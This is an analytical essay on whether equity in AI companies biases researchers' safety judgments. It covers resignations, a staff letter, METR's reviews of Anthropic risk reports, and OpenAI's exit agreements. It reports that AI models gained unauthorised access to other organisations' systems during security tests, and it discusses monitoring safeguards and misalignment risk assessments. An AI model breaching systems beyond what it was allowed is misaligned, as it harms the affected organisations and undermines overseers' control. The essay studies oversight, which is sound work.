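In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether securitisation managers foresaw the housing crash by examining the homes they bought for themselves. They used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers from 2000 to 2010, drawing the sample mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold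 homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

The managers did neither. In 2005 they bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacement homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. The gap with analysts remained after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, but the gap with lawyers was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the managers' return on homes and cash over the whole period was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. The difference in buying between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than in New York.

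Rising pay alone does not seem to explain this, although the managers' average income at the time of purchase was about $92,000 higher in the boom years than before. People who expected the boom to end should have bought homes that were cheap relative to that temporary income, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers did. The managers also sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

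This is strong evidence of what the managers believed, because they were risking their own money and nobody was asking for their opinion. It is much weaker evidence that their stake in the mortgage business caused the belief, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that business. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't distinguish between the possible reasons for the managers' unawareness, and that a fully rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. They also couldn't see whether any managers had made offsetting bets elsewhere, although they argue that betting against house prices was difficult at the time.

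Managers who issued mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse when trading their own homes than managers who bought such securities as investments. That fits the idea that selling a product makes people believe in it. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best. Either conformity within firms or hiring like-minded people would produce that pattern.

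A preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), included real estate lawyers, who knew the property market but did not work in securitisation. They did better with their own homes than the managers did. If the comparison is sound, informed people could have done better, and the managers' mistake was not just bad luck. The closest equivalent in AI would be a technically expert evaluator with no shares or employer in the industry.

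It would be harder to infer beliefs from investments for AI researchers than for bankers. A banker who expects house prices to fall can protect herself by selling her house, but selling Halden shares would not protect Petra from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Keeping them is therefore weak evidence that she thinks the technology is safe.

### Sponsored research

Medicine has much more evidence, but nearly all of it is correlational. Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence for the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an edition of their review that covered 48 papers, each comparing studies of drugs or medical devices by who funded them. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less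 likely to find harms.

The pattern extends to food. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study than when industry had not. Among the 35 intervention studies, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

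Several kinds of behaviour could explain these numbers, and a count of favourable results isn't enough to distinguish them. A company might choose its questions selectively, paying only for trials it expects to succeed. It might leave bad results unpublished, which changes what the public reads but not what its investigators believe. Or its investigators might sincerely interpret ambiguous data in its favour.

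Some evidence points to differences in how sponsored researchers work. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008) graded 39 papers that pooled earlier trials to compare drugs. On a quality scale from 0 to 7, the median score was 2.5 for papers with industry support and 6 for those with non-profit support or none. Lower-quality analysis leaves researchers more room to reach a preferred answer, whether they want to mislead their readers or have misled themselves.

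Industry sponsorship doesn't always go with more favorable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 preclinical studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs. Studies without industry funding reported effects more than twice as large as studies with it did, although only three of the 49 had industry funding alone. Macleod (2014) discusses this finding in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, but accepts that industry-sponsored clinical trials overstate benefits on average.

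A plausible explanation is that a company needs accurate early results to decide whether to spend heavily on human trials, while a university laboratory may have more to gain from a striking result. Halden's internal tests could likewise be more accurate than its published ones, at least where it relies on them to decide what to build. Whether a financial interest favours accuracy depends on how the funder will use the results.

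### Would AI researchers be more biased or less?

Questions about AI risk leave more room for interpretation than the value of a motorcycle claim. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate a dispute in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Giving the negotiators more background information made their judgments of a fair outcome more self-serving. The experiment tested judgments of fairness rather than fact, but a long technical evaluation could have the same effect, because someone who reads hundreds of pages about a model can nearly always find something that supports the answer she prefers.

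Researchers judging AI risk also get slower and less informative feedback than lawyers do. A lawyer who overrates her case will eventually lose in court, though Babcock and colleagues suggest she may then blame the judge. But a researcher who underrates a small risk of disaster will usually see nothing go wrong. If every release carried a 1% chance of disaster, ten releases would still pass safely about 90% of the time, and she would probably become more confident with each one. Equity should have much less influence on her judgment of whether a model can solve a set of programming problems, because she can check that in an afternoon.

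The main counterargument is that AI researchers would be among the victims of a catastrophe. An auditor who approves bad accounts will probably survive the consequences, but a researcher who wrongly declares a model safe could die, and so could her children. That should give her a powerful reason to get the answer right.

How strongly concern for her own safety motivates Petra to report depends on the probabilities and the money involved. Suppose she thinks the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill her, and that reporting her three runs would cut that chance by a tenth. Reporting then lowers her risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $100 to her if she values her life at $10 million. If the report takes 2% off Halden's share price, her full grant loses $48,000. The loss would also come soon and be easy to see, whereas the benefit is a slightly smaller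 chance of something that may never happen. The money could plausibly influence her more from day to day.

One good reply is that Petra may think the danger is far greater. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the same report is worth $50,000 to her, slightly more than it costs. Another is that most people care about others. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average. Even if Petra would pay only one dollar to save a stranger's life, the report would be worth $80,000 to her. On this view, only an extraordinarily selfish person would base the decision on her shares.

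But both replies depend on her estimate of the danger, which motivated reasoning would change. If Petra persuades herself that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, then by her estimate the report saves only 800 lives on average, and at a dollar per life it is no longer worth $48,000. She can reach this conclusion without feeling that she has put money before lives. Concern for other people therefore protects better against knowingly keeping quiet than against sincerely underestimating the risk.

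The securitisation managers had plenty of their own money at risk in the housing market through their homes, and it did not make them cautious. The comparison with AI researchers is imperfect, because losing money on a house is much less frightening than dying. But greater fear doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Believing that one's own work could kill one's family is unpleasant, and a researcher can escape that belief by deciding that the risk is small.

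The experiments on roles give a better reason to doubt that the findings transfer. The law students leaned towards whichever side they had to argue. Petra's job is to look for dangerous abilities, so she may see herself as on the safety team's side rather than Halden's, and be too ready to see danger. A colleague who helped train the model may have just as many shares but a very different role. If equity is the main influence, the two should make similar errors about the model, but if roles matter more, they should err in opposite directions.

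Her work may also protect her to some extent, because she spends her days listing what might be wrong with Halden's product, which resembles the exercise that helped the business students. Spamann's law students give some reason for caution, since they were biased even though legal training teaches people to weigh both sides of an argument. The business students' exercise was also closer to listing the faults in one's own conclusion that the model is safe than to listing the model's faults.

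AI companies could test much of this directly. Halden and a rival could show their researchers the same anonymised test results, randomly tell half of each group that the model was their own company's, and pay everyone for agreeing with a panel of outside experts. A gap between the two halves would show that people judge their own company's models more kindly. A wider gap among researchers with more equity would suggest that money adds to the effect, although those researchers would probably also have worked at the company longer.

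## What AI researchers with shares have said about risk

Several researchers with valuable shares in AI companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. This seems to refute the prediction that equity biases judgment towards good news and so makes researchers tend to say the risks are small. But it matters whether they were talking about AI in general or about their own company's current models.

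### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to build the technology before a less responsible rival did.

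Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would have started to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He kept equity in OpenAI, however. A warning that frightened investors away from AI would have cost him money on those shares, while a warning that hurt only Anthropic might have raised their value. He criticised both companies, and OpenAI's staff more harshly, so it is hard to see a financial motive in what he said.

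He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular wrong, though Mills calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future because he thought people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models.

His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, since few people give up a large sum for a belief they don't hold. But we can infer little from it about how equity affects everyone else, because Anthropic has thousands of employees, and a colleague who had the same worries but stayed for the shares would not have made the news.

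Coxon's timing was also unusual. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills notes that they left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If researchers often wait for their shares, equity delays their warnings even when it doesn't change their beliefs. This could be tested by checking whether safety resignations cluster just after vesting dates and tender offers. Some people would not fit the pattern, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024.

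Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks also said existing alignment methods could only "nudge" models towards better behaviour.

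The size of each man's stake isn't public, but employees at their company held many millions of dollars in equity on average. Hubinger's estimate was not low for the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The survey was four years old and its questions differed from the one Hubinger was answering, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that working at Anthropic has made him complacent about AI in general.

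He was much less worried about Anthropic's own models, at least in 2025. He was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". This is consistent with his later estimate of 10%, because the report covered models in use that summer and the estimate covers anything that anyone might build in a decade. But the 10% and the warning in Anthropic's prospectus apply to the whole industry, and nearly all the most dramatic public statements are about AI in general. Equity is much more likely to bias judgments about the company's own current models.

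### The staff letter

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter about the speed of AI development (Stan, 2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems (Pacing the Frontier, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

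Some of the people with the most to lose financially signed, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, whose stakes were each worth more than $20 billion when the company listed in November. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

The signatories gave up fairly little by signing, however. They asked only for the means to slow down, which the world might never use. Any slowdown would also apply to all the leading companies, so nobody was offering to let a rival get ahead. In a comment published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people more time, but that no single actor is willing to stop alone. A collective slowdown could still hurt shareholders, because investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, or it could help them if it stopped newer companies from catching up with the leaders.

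The letter is also weak evidence of what the average employee thought. It shows that at least 1,300 people were concerned enough to say so. But Anthropic alone had 5,300 staff by November, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have been only a quarter of the company. Someone who didn't sign may have been unworried, disliked the wording or never seen the letter.

Confidentiality is another reason why the public record consists mainly of general warnings. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone without revealing anything confidential, but usually can't publish a worrying test result. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, for allegedly sharing confidential information, showed that employees who publish such results might lose their jobs. The public may therefore hear very little of what employees with shares think about the questions on which their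 shares are most likely to bias them.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people dismiss these warnings as advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. The timing gives this view some support, since the staff letter and the replies to Coxon came after Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June and before it listed. Anthropic then told investors in its prospectus that its safeguards might prove inadequate, NPR reports, and went on to raise a record sum. But companies also put warnings in a prospectus for legal protection, because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk.

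Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fear of extinction within the company was "not a marketing stunt". He had given up his Anthropic equity, so he had no obvious reason to help market the company. Hubinger's statement would also be poor marketing, because he said that his employer had no plan for the hardest part. A seller would benefit more from saying that the technology is dangerous and that the company can handle it. Amodei came closer to that message at the listing ceremony, when he said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

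Another explanation for the timing is that, in the months before Coxon resigned, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which Nolan reports alarmed many researchers in the industry. Anthropic's concern about safety also predates its need for customers. According to Nolan's account of its culture, the company had a safety team before it had a product.

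Researchers' private estimates of the risk would be the best evidence on whether their warnings are marketing. If they gave journalists a 10% chance of extinction but told close colleagues 1%, the marketing theory would look strong. It would also gain support if warnings became more frequent before each funding round and then died away, regardless of changes in the models. Without such evidence, marketing seems to explain why companies tolerate the warnings better than it explains why researchers believe them, since a company can benefit just as easily from a warning that is sincere.

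### Worried before they joined

Many of the people giving these warnings were worried before they owned any shares. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of their early hires came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Their concern may largely reflect whom Anthropic recruited, so it may be weak evidence of how equity affected them later.

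This could even hide a strong bias. Suppose Halden's first 100 employees joined because they feared AI, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They received large grants, and their estimate fell to 15% as the shares rose in value. Another 400 people joined later for ordinary reasons, with much smaller grants and an estimate of 5%, which fell to 4%. The senior staff, who own the most, would then have an estimate nearly four times as high as everyone else's. This matches the pattern Marks described, yet in this example equity has lowered everyone's estimate, and the senior staff's the most.

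A single survey can't distinguish this case from one in which equity has no effect. Halden would have to ask recruits for a private estimate of AI's dangers in general before their first shares vested, then ask again every year. If their estimates held steady while their holdings grew from nothing to several million dollars, the simplest explanation would be that equity doesn't affect them. If the estimates fell, and fell furthest among people with the largest gains, that would point to bias. Researchers without equity should answer the same questions, because progress in alignment research might lower everyone's estimates.

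### The decision to keep building

Equity could also affect what a researcher thinks should be done about the danger without changing her estimate of it. Marks wrote that companies keep building AI that they think could cause extinction partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. A researcher can justify continuing even if she thinks the danger is large, as long as she believes it would be greater if her company stopped.

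Suppose Petra thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% if Halden keeps building and 15% if Halden stops and a careless rival takes the lead. She concludes that Halden should continue. But if an unbiased person with the same evidence would put the second number at 11%, Halden should stop. Petra's only error is overestimating the risk from the rival, so an observer who knew only her alarming 12% estimate would think the money had not affected her judgment.

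Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this explanation. He told Mills that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He may have misjudged how much paranoia was excessive, and loyalty to a team alone can lead people without shares to overestimate the threat from a rival.

Amodei has given a fuller argument for continuing. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises industry standards by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a long reply in which Amodei says the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier. The argument may well be correct, but it is also very convenient for a shareholder, because it makes commercial success a means to safety, and anyone who accepts it will seldom have to choose between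 the two.

A survey could test for this bias by asking staff at several companies how much safer or more dangerous the world would be if each company stopped. If equity matters, people with larger holdings should rate their own company's continued work as more valuable, even after controlling for seniority and length of service. Someone who says they continue only because of rivals should also become more willing to stop if those rivals slow down. If they found a new reason to continue, their original one would look less sincere.

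### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. Most of the people who write the reports presumably own Anthropic shares, while METR is a nonprofit with no shares to give its reviewers. The reports and reviews can therefore be compared on the judgments that equity is most likely to affect.

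METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found its evidence inadequate, but still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and thought it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

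In August Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept the risk from automated research at "low", as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that misalignment risk was low because the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment was unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

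Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

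METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also published a separate assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 alongside the review. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

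METR agreed with the company's overall rating all three times, which counts against the idea that equity had badly distorted Anthropic's judgment. But whenever they disagreed on something, METR thought Anthropic was more confident than its evidence allowed or had understated something worrying. The disagreement over safeguards is perhaps the most telling, because employees have a reason to think well of safeguards their own company built.

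But shares are only one of many differences between the two groups. Anthropic's authors could draw on everything the company knew, while Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report. METR had far more access for its November review, but it wrote almost four months after the date the report covered, when later progress may have made the earlier trend easier to see. Anthropic also had to decide whether its models had crossed a threshold it had set for itself, while METR had to look for weaknesses in the argument, and a reviewer with that task will report overconfidence more readily than excessive caution. Two reviews of the August report can't show how much of the gap came from information, timing, role, loyalty or equity.

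A shareholder could gain from either a high or a low estimate of the acceleration, but a high estimate in a risk report might oblige the company to take further precautions, so the company has a reason to prefer a low one. There is also an innocent explanation, since ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning the models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

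### What Anthropic disclosed about itself

The August report disclosed a good deal that a company bent on protecting its valuation would have left out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through several of these disclosures, including that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and had at one point failed to monitor unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are evidence against deliberate concealment, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because someone can report an embarrassing fact honestly and still underestimate how serious it is.

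On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, its staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company says the first search missed the set because of its method, which it chose so that it could disclose the incidents quickly.

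Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents was more contentious. In a letter to Congress, it described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz notes that the company later backed away from that letter. There was a real misconfiguration, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access when they were connected. Petra faced a similar question when she found a real fault in her test and had to decide whether it explained the three bad runs. The letter is the sort of lenient judgment one would expect from people with a stake in the answer. But companies draft letters to Congress to protect themselves, so it may not reflect what Anthropic's researchers believed.

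### METR's own ties

METR is not perfectly neutral either. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this acknowledgement and argues that accountants' independence standards would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the task, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

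METR acknowledges on its home page that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which usage is billed), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator who relies on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted material, including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, on the grounds that the material could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check an important part of METR's assessment.

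Donations could create a less visible financial tie to an AI company. Suppose a founder of Halden funds half of an evaluator's budget each year with Halden shares. If the share price fell by 20%, the evaluator would lose a tenth of its budget, even if none of its staff owned shares. This could easily happen in AI safety, since Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their stock to philanthropy. METR's home page doesn't name its donors, so it doesn't show whether any of METR's money came from equity in an AI company.

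These ties make METR's agreement with Anthropic less reassuring, because friends who share an office may also share assumptions. METR's criticisms probably deserve more weight, because they went against both its social ties and its interest in keeping access.

A better comparison may soon be possible. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. If those evaluators and Anthropic's own staff wrote down their estimates separately before discussing them, differences in access could no longer explain much of the gap, though differences in role and loyalty still could.

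### Will the listing change safety decisions?

Anthropic's listing in November made the financial stakes larger and more visible. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, was more concerned about its decisions than its culture. He expects that when a choice made for safety hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will put pressure on the company.

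Amodei replied on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. He had defended its record in October in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies. Mowshowitz summarises both men's lists. Amodei's included support for a Californian AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to computing deals worth $500 billion and to a new version of Anthropic's safety policy without the company's earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility.

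Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. The list does show that a company with many shareholders on its staff can give up revenue for safety. But Anthropic made all of those choices while it was private and had no public share price to fall. A long delay to an important model in 2027, despite a falling share price, would be much better evidence for Amodei's view. If Anthropic began testing models for less time before release, that would support Tallarita's view, although competition could lead a company to do the same even if its staff held no shares.

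Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one safeguard against this pressure. It can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. The trustees could therefore support a costly delay without losing any money. But their power depends on people who do own shares. All seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more testing, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and override their control.

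## How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

There is only indirect evidence that equity changes what AI researchers believe, but much more direct evidence that a company has used it to control what they say, because OpenAI put its terms in writing and former employees passed them to a journalist. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May 2024, that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing all their vested equity. Her second Vox article, five days later, reproduced the key documents.

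### The clause on page 51

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through a group of holding companies named Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set out what happened to the units when someone left. Departing employees lost their unvested units, as they would at most companies. Under an unusual clause on page 51, they also had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company, or their vested units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" as of the day they left.

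The agreement did not include the text of this release. It required only that the release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", with three limits, none of which concerned speech. OpenAI could not use the release to remove an employee's right to indemnification, to avoid certain payments that were late through its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or to escape claims about events after her departure. A recruit who read to page 51 would have learned that she would one day have to sign a release, but not that it would forbid her to criticise OpenAI.

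Other clauses gave OpenAI more ways to put pressure on former staff. It could buy back their units for cash at "fair market value" whenever it chose. If it removed someone because it judged, in good faith, that their continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, it could cancel their units. Nobody could transfer units without its consent, so a former employee who fell out with OpenAI couldn't simply find another buyer. OpenAI also decided who could sell in a tender offer, when, and at what price.

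### The letter and the release

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter with the release. In one such letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Diane Yoon, the company's head of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then its general counsel, signed the letter.

In much of the release, the employee gave up legal claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination, defamation and retaliation for whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. She also made several promises unrelated to lawsuits.

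One of the exit agreements was a non-disparagement agreement. It barred the departing employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. It had no exception for true statements and no end date.

An employee who signed the release also had to keep its terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but if her mother told a friend, the employee was liable. Piper reports that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would have breached it. Former employees therefore couldn't explain their silence, and current employees had little chance of learning about the terms before they left.

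Even after she signed, OpenAI could recover the units, along with its legal fees, if it later established that she had broken one of these promises. It would have had to do so in private arbitration in San Francisco, where each side paid half the cost of the proceedings and the loser normally paid the winner's lawyers. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company, but the release required OpenAI to prove a breach first.

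The release still allowed former employees to warn some officials, but not to repeat the criticism to journalists. They could file a charge with a government agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. They could also obey a court order, although they had to tell OpenAI about it promptly, and they kept their labour-law rights to act together with colleagues. But they gave up any money they might have received from an agency's proceedings. A whistleblower complaint to the US securities regulator later raised this kind of waiver.

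### Seven days to sign

The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but Vox found two cases in which the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven days. One person asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

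Most departing employees signed the release OpenAI offered them. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline still had 53 days under the equity terms to sign a release that OpenAI found acceptable, but the only one it had offered her was now void. She could not safely assume that OpenAI would offer another, or that a new one would be milder.

One former employee who didn't sign hired a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him different papers. The company no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other chance to sell that it arranged. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) found that the exit papers also required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

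Because OpenAI was private, exclusion from tender offers could leave former employees with units worth millions on paper that they couldn't sell. They would still own the units and might be able to sell them if the company went public, but they would have to wait an unknown number of years and bear all the risk of a fall in value.

### Why this differs from paying for silence

Suppose Petra leaves Halden after two years with 20,000 vested shares worth $1.2 million. Halden offers her $100,000 in severance if she promises never to criticise it. If she refuses, she still has her shares. Now suppose Halden offers no severance but will cancel her shares unless she makes the same promise. If she refuses, she loses $1.2 million that she may have been counting on to buy a house.

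Threatening to take away Petra's shares unless she signs is different from offering her the same money to sign, because she worked for two years on the understanding that the shares were pay. The difference may not matter on her last day, when signing leaves her $1.2 million richer than not signing in either case. But it matters when she is hired. Business Insider notes that start-up employees accept relatively low starting salaries in return for equity that might be worth millions. If Halden had told Petra at the start that keeping the shares would also require lifelong silence, she could have asked for more of them or worked elsewhere.

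Severance is also expensive, so Halden must decide whose silence is worth buying. It would probably not pay $100,000 each to 500 people who have nothing bad to say. But threatening to cancel shares costs almost nothing as long as people give in, so Halden can demand silence from everyone, including people whose criticisms it can't foresee.

The pressure also falls most heavily on long-serving employees, who usually have more vested equity and know more about how the company makes decisions. Because OpenAI could try to recover the units after a later breach, the amount a former employee could lose by speaking would have risen with the company's valuation. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in spring 2024 and at $852 billion in 2026. A former employee with $1 million in units in spring 2024 could have had several million dollars at risk by 2026, even after new investors had diluted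 her stake.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Control over resales is more common. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion. That difference may be why OpenAI turned to the threat about tender offers when an employee with a lawyer challenged the cancellation threat.

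### Was the promise binding?

The employee's promise of silence needed consideration to be binding, meaning OpenAI had to give her something in return that she was not already entitled to. The only benefit the release named for her was keeping her vested units. If she already owned those units, OpenAI was giving her nothing new, and the promise should not have bound her.

*Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a valid contract requires a "meeting of the minds". When staff joined, their paperwork told them only that they would have to sign a general release, which most people would take to mean a waiver of legal claims. Employees who agreed to give up the right to sue had not agreed to give up the right to criticise, so OpenAI could not add a promise not to criticise when they left without offering something in return.

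OpenAI could have replied that letting her keep the units was a real benefit, because the equity terms had always made them conditional on a release that the company found acceptable. Companies can likewise make a bonus conditional on a release, and an employee who refuses to sign has no right to the bonus.

This reply works only if "acceptable to the Company" allowed OpenAI to demand almost anything. The clause described a release of claims. If OpenAI could add a lifelong ban on criticism because it found releases without one unacceptable, it could have added any other demand on the same grounds, however unrelated to legal claims. Courts often expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. On that reading, an employee who offered to sign a plain waiver of claims would have met the condition, and OpenAI would have owed her the units even if she didn't promise to stay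 silent. This seems the better reading, but a court might not have adopted it.

The forum post is limited because its author had not seen the contracts and relied on general principles of contract law. The author also warned that Californian statutes might overturn the whole analysis. Californian law governed the release, while the Aestas agreement belonged to a Delaware company, so a court might have had to look at both states' rules. The court might also have found some consideration elsewhere in the release, for example in OpenAI's promise to arbitrate disputes.

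The argument is even weaker against the threat about tender offers. The Aestas agreement let the company decide who could sell, so a former employee had no clear right to take part. A place in a tender offer could therefore count as something new, which the earlier version of the deal seemed to lack. An employee might still argue that OpenAI was again using its discretion in bad faith, but she could no longer argue simply that the company was offering her what she already owned.

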